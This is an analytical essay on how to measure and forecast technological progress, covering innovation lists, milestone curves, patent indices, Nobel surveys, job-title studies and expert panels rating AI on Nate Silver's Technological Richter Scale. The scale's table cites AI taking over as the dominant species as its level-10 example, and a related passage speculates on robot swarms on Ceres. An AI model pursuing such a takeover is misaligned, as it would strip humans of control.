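Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026) compiled a much longer list for *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*. They used language models to find English Wikipedia articles about technological innovations and record when and where each innovation first worked, which gave them 54,079 innovations up to 1999. Innovations per head rise enormously over the very long run. In the United States they have risen for two centuries, although Britain's rate stagnated and those of Germany and France fell after the Second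 World War. These results are hard to reconcile with a general decline since 1873, though fast population growth in countries that invent little could still lower the world average.

Wikipedia's volunteers may write more about recent technology. Buera and colleagues checked their data against patents and found no strong bias towards English-speaking countries, but that check compares countries between 1960 and 1999, so it doesn't test for a bias towards recent centuries. Their dating is also imperfect, since they list the high-pressure steam locomotive under 1836 although Richard Trevithick ran one in 1804. A 32-year error makes no difference to a comparison of centuries, but it would matter a lot in a claim about five years.

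### Lists that always accelerate

Kurzweil's milestones run from the origin of life to the personal computer. He plotted the time between each milestone and the next against how long ago the earlier milestone happened, and the gaps shrink steadily towards the present. *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* fits a curve to his points and finds that, on this curve, the rate of change becomes infinite in 2029. The Russian researcher Alexander Panov had reached a similar result in 2003 from different sources.

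A compiler can produce this pattern even if history did not accelerate. Suppose the compiler remembers four great events from between 10 and 100 years ago, four from between 100 and 1,000 years ago, and so on, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The next event comes 440 years after one that happened 1,000 years ago, 44 years after one that happened 100 years ago, and about four years after one that happened 10 years ago, so the gaps shrink toward zero as the events approach the year the list was compiled.

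If fading memory explains the curves, lists made at different dates should each put the singularity not long after the list was made. An early example gives this some support. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams divided history into ever-shorter phases and calculated that human thought would reach its limit in 1921, or about 2025 if he moved one of his dates. Panov and Kurzweil used different sources, but both were looking back from the early 2000s. The acceleration may still be partly real, since estimates of world output over ten thousand years also show acceleration and don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones.

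The physicist Theodore Modis tried to make such lists rigorous. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, combined 302 dates from thirteen lists into 28 milestones. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brought multiplied by the time until the next one:

$$I = \Delta C \times \Delta T$$

He then assumed that all the milestones were equally important. With *I* fixed, a shorter gap Δ*T* means a larger change Δ*C*. A milestone followed by another after ten years therefore counts as a hundred times as much change as one followed by another after a thousand years, whatever the two events were. For the twentieth century he had only his own list and one by the astronomer Carl Sagan, which had problems with its dates.

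Modis fitted two curves to the milestones. The exponential curve predicted further milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, while the S-shaped curve, which fitted slightly better, predicted a single milestone around 2033. In an update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* twenty years later, he reported that none of the three milestones predicted by the exponential curve had appeared. But someone who counted the iPhone (2007), CRISPR gene editing (2012) and the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots (2017), would have found that curve's dates nearly right.

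In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) now counts AI as a milestone comparable to the Internet and expects the next one around 2050. He had forecast the AI-era milestone for 2033, so by his count it came at least eight years early. Nobody can say whether this counts against his curve, because he both made the forecast and decided what qualified as a milestone.

A list of inventions, patents and discoveries compiled in 2000 would have shown more progress in the twentieth century than in the nineteenth. But a list compiled in 1900 would probably have shown more progress in the nineteenth century than in the eighteenth, even if the pace had never changed.

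### Comparing the wording of patents

Patent offices keep complete records, so counting patents doesn't rely on anyone's memory. But patents vary greatly in importance, and the usual way of weighting them, by how often later patents cite them, works badly for old ones because the American patent office has recorded citations consistently only since 1947. By 2018, Alexander Graham Bell's telephone patent had received 10 citations, while a 2002 patent for a way of swinging on a swing had received 11, including some from patents on modifying DNA.

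*Measuring Technological Innovation over the Long Run* (Kelly, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) compared the text of over nine million American patents from 1840 to 2010 to find those that differed from earlier patents and resembled later ones.

They gave each term in a patent more weight the more often the patent used it and the rarer it had been in earlier patents. When Nikola Tesla patented a motor in 1888, "alternating current" was a new phrase, so it counts heavily when his patent is compared with later ones. A 1990 General Motors patent used the same phrase after tens of thousands of others had done so, and it gets little credit for that. Each pair of patents *i* and *j* then receives a similarity score *ρ* between 0 (no terms in common) and 1 (the same terms in the same proportions). The importance of patent *j* is the sum of its similarities to patents filed in the next ten years,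 divided by the sum for the previous five:

$$q_j = \frac{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{next 10 years}} \rho_{ij}}{\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{previous 5 years}} \rho_{ij}}$$

Language changes and old documents scan badly, so Kelly, Papanikolaou and their colleagues subtracted from each patent's importance the average for all patents issued in the same year. They called the top 10% of the whole collection breakthroughs and counted them per head of the US population. Three periods stand out: 1870 to 1880, with the telephone and electric light; 1920 to 1935, with plastics and other chemicals; and 1985 onwards, with computing, genetics and telecommunications. The economist Robert Gordon regards the recent changes as much smaller than the earlier ones, but Kelly and Papanikolaou's team considers the current wave comparable to the earlier booms, according to Poets&Quants (2019).

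The method is good at picking out famous inventions. On a list of about 250 historically significant patents, the average one ranked above 74% of all patents, compared with 54% when ranked by citations. When each patent is compared only with others from the same year, the gap narrows to 78% versus 69%. The method also ranks some of them very low, putting pasteurization and Morse code in the bottom fifth.

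The index is much weaker at comparing distant periods. If every patent became more important by the same amount, subtracting the yearly average would remove the entire gain. If importance were spread in the same way every year, the index would equal a tenth of the number of patents per person. That number rose sharply after 1980, partly because companies began patenting software, so some of the latest wave may come from changes in what people patent. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge the software problem.

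Their case against using citations is also partly circular. The years after 1980 score far higher than any earlier period on a citation index, and they attribute this to the index because they believe the inventions of 1850 to 1940 were at least as important as recent ones. They may well be right, but their comparison between periods then rests partly on that prior belief.

In 2000, this method couldn't have compared the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, because the data leave out the first forty years of the nineteenth century and the ten-year forward window would have excluded the 1990s.

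### Asking scientists to choose

Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen showed physicists pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries, such as the neutron and the afterglow of the Big Bang, and asked which had contributed more to scientific understanding. The 93 physicists, from leading departments, judged 1,370 pairs, or about 15 each. A decade's score is the chance that physicists would prefer a discovery from that decade to one from another. Collison and Nielsen dated each discovery by when it was made, not when it won the prize (Nanopolitan, 2018).

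Physics did best between the 1910s and the 1930s, when quantum mechanics developed, and has mostly declined since. Chemists and medical researchers preferred discoveries from the second half of the century to those from the first. In *Science is getting harder*, the economist Matt Clancy finds no clear trend within that second half, but still considers this a bad sign. The number of scientists and papers rose substantially between 1950 and 1980, so the Nobel committees had many more discoveries to choose from, and the ones they chose should have been better.

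The obvious objection is that scientists have had less time to build on recent work, whereas they have had a century to build on quantum mechanics, which every physics student learns. The survey also stops at the end of the 1980s, because only three later discoveries had won the prize by 2018, too few to rate. Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018) quotes Collison and Nielsen calling that shortage "itself suggestive".

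Nobel Prizes now come longer after the discoveries they honour. Della Briotta Parolo, Pan and colleagues (2014), in *The Nobel Prize delay*, found that only 11% of physics prizes before 1940 came more than 20 years after the discovery, compared with 60% after 1985. In medicine the share rose from 24% to 49%. The delay may mean that great discoveries have become rarer, or that there are so many that the committees, which can honour at most two discoveries per field each year, have built up a backlog.

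Della Briotta Parolo and colleagues reject the backlog explanation because committees still reward some discoveries quickly, such as graphene. Clancy makes the same point about CRISPR, which won a Nobel Prize in 2020, eight years after the main work. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, since a committee with a long backlog could still reward the most spectacular discoveries first. A better test would be to repeat the survey every twenty years with the same pairs of discoveries. If discoveries from the 1980s gained on those from the 1920s each time, that would show that recent work had needed longer for its importance to be recognized.

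The limit on prizes is a more basic problem, because the number of prizes would stay the same even if the number of great discoveries tripled. The survey could detect the increase only as a rise in the average quality of the winners. Rankings also don't measure how much better one discovery is than another, so nobody can convert them into years of progress.

The prizes began in 1901, so in 2000 this survey couldn't have compared the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. Someone could have used the same method with a list of nineteenth-century discoveries, such as electromagnetic induction and the periodic table. That would have shown which century's best discoveries scientists prefer, but not which century had more progress in total.

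### Tracking one technology

*A dark age of Innovation?* (Nova, 2005) quotes a reply to Huebner from Eric Drexler, an early theorist of nanotechnology. Drexler recommends a more direct method, tracking capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computing, and notes that only some of these have grown exponentially.

The best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It provides an unusually clear baseline. If ten years of progress happened in two, the number would rise 32-fold instead of doubling, and observers could check this by examining chips under a microscope.

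A single curve is a weak test because it covers so little. Even for chips, the choice of measure matters, because clock speeds (how many steps a processor takes per second) levelled off in the mid-2000s while transistor counts kept rising. Moore's law also can't be used for comparisons with the nineteenth century, because transistors and chips didn't exist then.

Transport speed does allow the comparison. A fast stagecoach went about 10 miles an hour in 1800, an express train about 60 in 1900, and an airliner about 550 in 2000. Speed rose sixfold in the nineteenth century and ninefold in the twentieth, so in proportional terms the twentieth century brought about 124 years of progress at the nineteenth-century rate. But airliners were already flying almost as fast in 1960 as in 2000, so apart from Concorde, speed barely rose in the last forty years of the century. Transport speed also doesn't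 measure progress in other technologies, such as the computer.

### When progress costs more research

A technology can improve at a steady rate even as the research needed to sustain that rate increases greatly. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, divided the growth rate of various technologies by the number of researchers working on them. They found that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research productivity on chips fell by 6.8% a year, according to the NBER's *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*. Crop yields kept growing by about 1.5% a year, but research productivity on crops fell by 4% to 6% a year. The results for medicine were more mixed.

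The finding depends partly on measuring progress in percentages. In absolute terms, chip researchers have become much more productive. Crop research looks worse by either measure, because the yearly gain in yield has grown more slowly than research effort.

This matters for claims about effort, such as "AI will do a century of research in a decade". For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant, as The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports. If that continues, and if the cost depends on how far technology has already come, then *E* years of research at today's level of effort buys the following number of years of progress:

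$$Y = 13 \log_2\left(1 + \frac{E \ln 2}{13}\right)$$

A hundred years of research at today's level would produce only about 35 years of progress. If "a century of research" instead means repeating all the effort of the past hundred years, it would produce 13 years of progress, because effort kept doubling and the whole century's total equals about 19 years at today's level. A full century of progress would take about 3,900 years of research at today's level, or ten years at 390 times the current effort.

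This formula leaves out the effort wasted when many researchers pursue the same idea at once. It also assumes that AI doesn't change how quickly ideas get harder to find. But it explains why MacAskill and Moorhouse need research effort to grow several hundredfold to get a tenfold acceleration in progress. Anyone grading a claim stated in terms of research effort should insist on a separate forecast of results.

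### Papers and proofs written with AI

The number of scientific papers is an even worse measure of progress than the number of researchers. Clancy reports that scientists published about two papers per author for most of the twentieth century, with a rise in recent decades. In 2000, a count of papers would have put the twentieth century far ahead of the nineteenth whatever the papers contained, mainly because there were so many more scientists.

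AI has already weakened the link between papers and effort. Kusumegi and colleagues, in *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (2025), looked for signs of AI-assisted writing in about two million preprints. Researchers who seemed to have adopted it later posted about a third more papers on a server used mainly by physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, and over 50% more on servers for biology and the social sciences. Papers with polished, complex prose used to be more likely to be accepted by a journal, but among the AI-assisted papers they were less likely to be. This is good evidence that AI speeds up writing, but it doesn't show that researchers discovered more.

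Hao and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026) that scientists who used AI in their research published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the range of topics they covered was about 5% narrower. The study goes back to 1980 and includes older kinds of machine learning. Ambitious scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools, so AI probably didn't cause the whole difference in output.

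Clancy describes a measure of topics that is harder to inflate. The information scientist Staša Milojević took random samples of 10,000 topics from the titles of papers and counted how many were distinct. Because the sample size is fixed, publishing more papers on the same subjects doesn't raise the count. The count rose for most of the twentieth century, then levelled off and recently began to fall.

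*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, a 2024 preprint by a doctoral student at MIT, seemed to provide the direct evidence that had been missing. It reported that an AI tool had led a company's scientists to discover 44% more materials and file 39% more patents. In May 2025, MIT said it had no confidence in the data and asked for the preprint's withdrawal.

Large numbers of AI-written patents could also distort the scores that Kelly and colleagues compute from patent text. Their method adds up a patent's similarity to later patents, so a thousand near-copies would make the original look like a breakthrough. Subtracting the yearly average wouldn't fix this, because the copies would raise some patents' scores much more than others. Performance curves don't have this problem because they track measurements, such as the number of transistors on a chip, that don't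 depend on how much is written about the technology.

In mathematics, proof-checking software such as Lean can confirm that an AI-written proof is valid. But there are infinitely many true theorems, most of no interest to anyone, so a count of valid proofs can rise as fast as computers can produce them. It is better to count solutions to problems that mathematicians had already listed as open, because nobody can add easy problems to the list afterwards.

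Even then, someone has to keep the list accurate. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. The model had found answers in papers others had already published. A grader who relied on the website's labels at the time would have counted ten discoveries when there were none. Mathematicians have since accepted some AI-produced proofs of Erdős problems as new.

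## Daily life as the test of "beyond recognition"

Many new proofs could leave most people's daily lives unchanged. "Beyond recognition" is a claim about people, and a forecaster who wants to test it has to specify the observer, the scene, and how long the observer has been away.

### Visitors from another time

*The end of economic growth* (Gordon, 2016) says that American life "changed beyond recognition" in the century after the Civil War, and much of its evidence comes from the home. In 1870 a working-class family carried water in from outside in pails, heated it over an open hearth and washed in a tub in the kitchen. Some people bathed once a month. By 1940 nearly every urban home had electricity, 94% had water and sewer pipes, more than 80% had an indoor flush toilet and 56% had a refrigerator. In Gordon's view, the microwave has been the only important new kitchen appliance since 1970,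 and fast progress has mostly been limited to entertainment, communications and computing.

The economist Paul Krugman (2016), in *Paul Krugman Reviews ‘The Rise and Fall of American Growth’*, turns this into a time-traveller test by imagining one of his readers walking into a 1940s apartment with a gas range, a refrigerator and a telephone. The visitor would miss television and the Internet but find the place basically functional. City people of 1940 who saw 1870-style homes, which still existed in the rural South, were "horrified and disgusted". By this test, daily life changed beyond recognition in the seventy years before 1940 but not in the seventy-odd years after. *Book Time #16*, a newsletter's review of Gordon's book, reaches the same result with two periods of equal length. Its traveller from 1916 is "utterly helpless" in 1970, while one from 1970 copes with the 2020s after a little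 instruction.

Krugman's visitor travels back in time, which measures how much comfort a person would lose, while the newsletter's visitors travel forward, which measures how much they would have to learn. Someone from 2026 can work a 1940 light switch, but someone from 1940 who arrived in 2026 would recognize the toilet and the cooker, then get stuck applying for a job or paying for parking, because both now tend to involve a phone and a password. A forecast needs the forward test, which makes recent decades look more eventful than the backward one does.

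The blogger Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015) set a much higher bar with the "Die Progress Unit", the time someone must travel into the future to die of shock at what they find. Urban's example is a person from 1750 who visits 2015. (In a talk that Knowledge at Wharton covered, the visitor is George Washington.) To shock someone else to death, the person from 1750 would have to fetch them from about 12,000 BC, before farming, because someone from 1500 wouldn't be shocked enough. The person from 12,000 BC would have to go back more than 100,000 years to do the same. Urban concludes that the unit keeps shrinking, from over 100,000 years to about 12,000 and then to a couple of hundred.

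Following Kurzweil, Urban thought the next unit might take only a couple of decades. By his figures, the unit shrank at least 8-fold and then about 45-fold, so repeating either drop would put the next fatal shock somewhere between 2021 and 2047. It is now past 2021, and a visitor from 2015 would still survive the shock of seeing the present.

A bigger problem is that Urban's last interval contains the whole of Gordon's special century. If invention had stopped in 1970, a visitor from 1750 would have been nearly as astonished in 2015, so Urban's example can't show whether progress in recent decades was fast or slow. Gordon's comparison can show this because it uses two periods of similar length.

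These visitors are imaginary, so each writer decides what shocks them. American Heritage's *When Our Ancestors Became Us* (2024) puts many Americans' change from a "practically medieval" existence to modern life between 1820 and about 1850. Gordon also calls the world of 1820 almost medieval, but he starts his revolution in 1870.

Real tests are rare. In *The 1900 House*, a British television series from 1999, a family lived in a house refitted to the standards of 1900. FEE, an American free-market foundation, reports that the chamber pots disgusted the children, the home-made shampoo didn't work, and both the family and the producers cheated. This supports Krugman's guess about going backwards, though the evidence is one family on television. People sometimes experience a jump forwards. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese soldier, hid in the Philippine jungle until 1974 because he didn't believe the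 Second World War had ended. He returned after 29 years to a transformed country and left within about a year to raise cattle in Brazil, but the decline of traditional values bothered him more than the machines did. A forecaster could find such observers regularly by asking people leaving prison after 25 years to run a fixed list of errands, and counting how many errands they could finish without help.

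### Newman's unrecognizable age

Steve Newman, of the Golden Gate Institute for AI, expects a bigger break than Gordon's. His essay *Presenting the Case That the Future Will Be Unrecognizable*, published on his blog Second Thoughts around the end of 2025, sets three conditions for an "Unrecognizable Age". AI must be able to do almost anything people can do, at least as fast and as well, including work that takes judgement or taste. Robots must come close to the same standard in physical work. Materials science and manufacturing must improve enough that people can build far more with less damage to the environment. Newman gives this combination the top score on the Technological Richter Scale, Nate Silver's ranking of technologies by their effect on society.

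The argument depends on how quickly AI can adapt. When machines took over a job in the past, the workers moved to one that machines couldn't do yet. If AI learns new jobs faster than people can retrain, workers will have no such jobs to move to. Newman would not be surprised if AI reached that point within decades, with the Unrecognizable Age following fairly soon after. He thinks the case for such AI within 50 years is strong, but he dismisses predictions of a revolution in the next few years.

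Newman's main evidence is a comparison of what computers could do at 25-year intervals. In 1950 they couldn't play a decent game of checkers. By 1975 they could make some medical diagnoses by following rules, though nobody used them for this in practice. By 2000 one had beaten the world chess champion, and by 2025 they could discuss any subject and beat elite programmers in competitions. He finds it hard to believe that another 50 years at that rate wouldn't be enough. He also points out that yearly spending on AI is already about 15 times the peak of the Apollo programme.

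One of Newman's readers objected that spending measures effort and that contest results measure only performance in contests. The reader also noted that world output has grown at a roughly constant percentage rate since 1950, although Newman describes accelerating growth. The reader's most interesting complaint was that AI doesn't seem to be getting more adaptable. GPT-4o turned a pile of handwritten documents into gibberish, and no coaching would have helped, but Gemini 3 could read them. If users have to wait for a new model each time, adaptability is the wrong word for what is improving. This weakens Newman's mechanism, but it may not matter much to a worker who needs years to retrain while new models come out every few months.

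Newman accepts that regulation, bottlenecks and politics will slow AI down, but only "for a while". To show how AI might get around them, he imagines ten thousand robots landing in 2055 on the asteroid Ceres, where they can build without needing permits or putting anyone out of work. Their numbers double every year, reaching ten million by 2065. The doubling time then falls to six months, and by 2075 there are ten trillion robots, alongside ten trillion digital minds doing research.

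The story works as a reply to the objections, but it doesn't quite fit the word "unrecognizable". Ten trillion robots on an asteroid could leave a kitchen in Ohio unchanged, at least until their products reached the shops. Newman grants that the new world may feel natural to people who live through it day by day, but says he can't picture it from today's vantage point. He doesn't say what an observer from today would be looking at, so a grader in 2075 could reach opposite verdicts by looking at the asteroid or the kitchen.

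### Counting new jobs, habits and possessions

Work fills much of the day, so one possible measure of change in daily life is the share of workers whose jobs did not exist decades earlier. The US Census Bureau asks people to describe their job in their own words, and its staff look up each answer in an index of about 35,000 titles. If an unlisted title keeps coming up, managers decide whether to add it. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of this index and excluded rewordings of existing titles. For example, "software applications developer" didn't count as new because "software developer" was already listed. They estimate that roughly 60% of Americans in 2018 worked in job titles added since 1940. The share was 74% for professionals and 46% for production workers.

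The bureau doesn't record how many people hold each title, so if 60% of the titles in an occupation are new, for example, Autor and colleagues assume that 60% of its workers do new work. They tested this assumption on records from 1940 that include people's own job descriptions. Occupations with more new titles did have more people in them, but the number of people rose less than one for one, so the 60% may well be too high.

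A newer study, *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026), gives a far smaller number. It uses detailed census and survey records and, according to an MIT summary, found that 18% of American workers in 2011–2023 held jobs introduced since 1970. The number is smaller partly because the count starts thirty years later. But if new titles had replaced old ones at a steady rate and reached 60% between 1940 and 2018, those added since 1970 would cover about 42% of workers by 2017, still more than double the newer figure. The rest of the gap could come from the change of method, a real slowdown after 1970, or both. A forecast that "most people will have jobs that don't exist today" should therefore specify how new jobs will be identified as well as the date.

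Job titles also reflect things other than technology. The bureau added "tattooer" in 1950, "sommelier" in 2010 and "drama therapist" in 2018. And a job can change completely while keeping the same name. Equitable Growth's *New data on the changing U.S. occupational structure* gives the example of nursing, which needed little or no training in the early twentieth century and now needs a medical education.

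Household adoption is simpler to measure. Americans had 8,000 registered motor vehicles in 1900, and thirty years later they had 89 for every 100 households. But adoption has a ceiling. Once every home has a flush toilet, the share of homes with one can't rise, however fast everything else is changing. A fair list therefore has to leave room for goods nobody has thought of yet.

Another option is the share of spending on goods that did not exist at the start of the period. Gordon puts all American spending on electronic entertainment, communications and information technology at about 7% of GDP in 2014, including spending on televisions, which predate 1970. The measure needs a rule for what counts as existing, since a few thousand rich Americans already had cars in 1900. Like GDP, it also gives little weight to anything cheap or free.

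Time-use surveys measure daily life most directly, because people record what they did and for how long. The economist Valerie Ramey estimated in 2009 that American women of working age spent only about six hours a week less on housework in 1965 than in 1900, even though electricity, running water and the washing machine arrived in those years. Between 1965 and 2005 the figure fell by another twelve hours, while men did more. Modern appliances did free women from long hours at the scrub board, as Gordon says, but families also came to expect cleaner clothes and more varied meals. However, the American survey mostly records a person's main activity, so an hour spent eating dinner while using a phone is recorded as an hour of dinner.

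### A threshold that 1900–1950 passes

Three of these measures for the United States illustrate how they could settle a claim. They cover work, time and the home, and none was close to its limit in 1975.

For work, divide jobs into farming, industry and services, and ask what share of workers would have to switch sector to turn the starting pattern into the final one:

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{k} \left| s_{k,\text{end}} - s_{k,\text{start}} \right|$$

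Here *s* is each sector's share of all workers. Farming's share fell from about 40% in 1900 to 12% in 1950 while industry and services both grew, so *D* is 28%. Between 1975 and 2025, farming's share fell from about 4% to under 2% and industry's from about 31% to 19%, so *D* is roughly 14%. For time, the measure is the average factory working week. For the home, it is the number of goods that spread from fewer than 10% of households to more than half.

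| Measure | 1900–1950 | 1975–2025 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who would have to switch sector | 28% | 14% | 20% |
| Change in the factory working week | 59 to 40 hours, down about a third | About 40 hours throughout | 20% |
| Goods that spread to most homes | At least 5 (electric light, telephone, car, refrigerator, radio) | At least 4 (microwave, computer, mobile phone, home Internet) | 4 |

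Suppose that life has changed beyond recognition if a half-century meets at least two of the three thresholds. By this test, life changed beyond recognition in 1900–1950, which meets all three, but not in 1975–2025, which meets one. The thresholds are an illustration, picked to produce this result, and the figures are rounded from official statistics and historians' estimates. The change of sectors in the 50 years since 1975 would have taken 25 years at the 1900–1950 rate.

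The verdict is sensitive to the choice of threshold and measure. If the sector threshold were lowered to 12%, the later period would pass as well. Using women's housework instead of the factory week would improve the result for the later decades and worsen it for the earlier ones. The near-tie on household goods is the most surprising line in the table, because the home is where Gordon's case looks strongest. A simple count treats a microwave as equal to electric light, though most people would give up the microwave first. Weighting the goods would fix that, but the weights would be a matter of judgment.

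These figures show each sector's share of people with jobs. If AI took over half of all office work and the displaced workers stayed out of work, those shares might hardly change. So a forward-looking version also needs to count all adults, with "no paid work" as a fourth group.

### Habit, place and what a visitor can't see

People get used to changes in their lives, so forecasters have good reason not to rely on memory. Gordon complains that we forget how recently we acquired our comforts, and The Correspondent makes the same point with a home appliance that impresses us less than an iPhone because it solved a problem nobody remembers having. If a forecaster asks people in 2036 whether life has changed beyond recognition, many will say no about changes that would have amazed them in 2026. Time diaries and ownership figures largely avoid this problem because they are recorded at the time.

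Two people of similar age can also disagree about the same decades. On the economics site Econlib, David Henderson quotes Larry Summers, who says he would miss relatively little in his childhood home, whereas his grandmother would have been "at sea" in hers. Henderson, who is four years older, grew up in Canada in a family that had no running water until he was about seven. He lists ten things he would miss if he went back to 1967, from an automatic washing machine to fresh vegetables in winter. Several of them, including the dishwasher and the second bathroom, were already on sale in 1967 but hadn't reached his family. Henderson says he could afford nearly all ten today on a third of his wealth, so falling prices matter as well as invention.

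Household averages show how unusual such a childhood was. By the late 1950s about 90% of American households had running water and an indoor flush toilet, according to *Farmstead Economics*, a blog post that draws on Gordon's book. Gordon's claim that life changed beyond recognition by 1940 excludes the rural South. Differences between countries are far larger. Farming employed more than three-quarters of Chinese workers in 1975 and employs less than a quarter now, so *D* for China is at least 50%, nearly twice the American figure for 1900–1950. Many Chinese people over sixty have seen life change beyond recognition, and much of the technology responsible was old. A forecast has to specify its population, and it should specify whether the spread of existing inventions counts.

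A visitor's impressions are also a poor guide to how much a change matters. Roughly one in five American children born in 1900 died before the age of five. By 1950 it was fewer than one in 25. Summers calls this decline the most important transformation of all, but someone walking down a street in 1950 would have noticed the cars instead. A city full of delivery robots would look astonishing, but the robots might save residents only ten minutes a day. A forecaster can add child deaths or years of healthy life to the list of measures, but should admit that this changes the question from whether people would recognize the world to whether it has got better.

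## Expert panels as the judges

When no statistic captures a change described as "beyond recognition", a forecaster can name the people who will decide whether it has happened and predict what they will say on a given date. Forecasters call this intersubjective resolution. For example, "Will AI matter as much as electricity by 2040?" fails the clairvoyance test, but a forecaster can instead ask whether more than half of 300 named people will answer yes to that question in January 2041. This version passes because a clairvoyant could look up the votes.

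When an expert panel judges a forecast, the result depends on the judges' opinions as well as the state of the world. The volunteers who graded Kurzweil's predictions read ordinary words in opposite ways, and experts do too. A vote produces a result even when the judges understood the question differently.

### Silver's ten levels

Judges can vote on a technology's rating on the Technological Richter Scale. Nate Silver, a statistician known for his election forecasts, introduced the scale in his 2024 book *On the Edge*, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it in full in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*.

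| Level | What it takes | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A half-formed thought | An idea in the shower |
| 2 | An idea someone uses but never spreads | A better way to brine a chicken |
| 3 | An entry in some official record | A patent or prototype |
| 4 | Somebody pays for it | Any invention that sells |
| 5 | Important in its category | Cool Ranch Doritos, a leading brand of windshield wipers |
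| 6 | A candidate for technology of the year | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (about 6.8) |
| 7 | A leading technology of the decade | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century | Cars, electricity, the internet |
| 9 | Among the most important inventions ever | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | Starts a new epoch for the planet | Humans becoming the dominant species, or AI taking that position from them |

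As with earthquakes, each level of Silver's scale is supposed to be ten times as powerful as the one below it and a tenth as common. Seismologists can measure how far the ground moves, but Silver doesn't name the quantity that grows tenfold. Size and rarity would also give different ratings if progress accelerated. If inventions as big as the car began to arrive every ten years, each would be an 8 by size and a 7 by rarity.

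People disagree about the boundaries between levels even for familiar inventions. Silver put the blockchain, the technology behind Bitcoin, in the 7s and the microwave oven at 6. Mowshowitz polled his followers, who ranked the blockchain below several of the 6s, and he would move it to a low 6 at best. He thinks credit cards and mobile phones could be rated 8. In another of his polls, electricity easily beat cars and the internet, though all three are at the same level.

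The top of the scale is no clearer. Silver gives nuclear weapons a 9 for their potential to destroy humanity, although he admits that their effect on daily life isn't obvious. His example of AI at level 10 is a machine takeover. Mowshowitz would give a 10 to any AI that is smarter than people, even if people stayed in charge, and he can hardly imagine AI reaching 9 without reaching 10 soon afterwards. A forecaster who shares that view would assign almost no probability to level 9.

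### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament with the 15% growth threshold, set up a standing panel in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on its first three surveys. The 339 experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answered the same questions.

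People with strong views on AI may be more willing to spend 45 minutes a month on such a survey. Of the experts who responded, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a long-standing interest in AI risks, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI companies made up 8% of respondents but 18% of those invited. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed.

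Each survey has five or six questions. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and accurate forecasters can win prizes. The institute prefers to settle questions with outside data, such as official job counts. If no data exist when a question comes due, it will ask the panelists for their best estimate of the true value.

A few questions rely on a small panel of specialists. One is whether AI will substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Five mathematicians from the relevant field would vote on whether the AI's contribution was original, important and unlikely to have come about without AI. They would have a much easier job than a panel judging AI's effect on society, because they would all be examining the same proof.

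Even careful wording can fail. The researchers had to discard a question about AI in schools because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

Many of the panel's forecasts for 2040 are concrete. In 2025 the median expert expected AI to use 12% of American electricity by then, up from about 1% in 2024, and 30% of American adults to turn to AI for companionship every day, up from 6%. The median expert also gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The median forecast was that drugs discovered with AI would make up 25% of the sales of newly approved drugs, but a quarter of the experts expected 10% or less and another quarter expected at least 50%.

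### AI's place on the scale by 2040

These forecasts don't provide an overall verdict, so the institute also asked panelists to divide 100% among levels 5 to 10 of Silver's scale, based on AI's "net impact" on society by the end of 2040. The word "net" adds another difficulty because a technology that did both enormous good and enormous harm could have a small net impact.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the question again between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the answers in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

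| Experts' average probabilities | Level 6 or below | Level 7 | Level 8 | Level 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 16% | about 21% | about 31% | 32% |
| Spring 2026 | about 5–10% | about 20–25% | 35% | 35% (24% and 11%) |

The approximate figures for 2025 come from subtracting published totals. Those for 2026 assume that the average level for all experts matched the average for those who answered both times. In 2026, superforecasters gave 34% to level 8, 23% to level 9 and 8.5% to level 10, almost the same as the experts. The public expected less impact.

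Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who took part in both surveys, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average rose only from 7.18 to 7.25. 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The share of experts who thought level 8 the most likely grew from 38% to 53%.

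An average level doesn't show how much the expected impact depends on the extremes. If each level is ten times as powerful as the last, and a level 8 technology counts as one unit, the experts' spring answers imply an expected impact of about 14 units. Eleven of those come from the 11% chance of level 10. A modest change in that probability would affect the expected impact far more than the rise in the share of experts who favour level 8.

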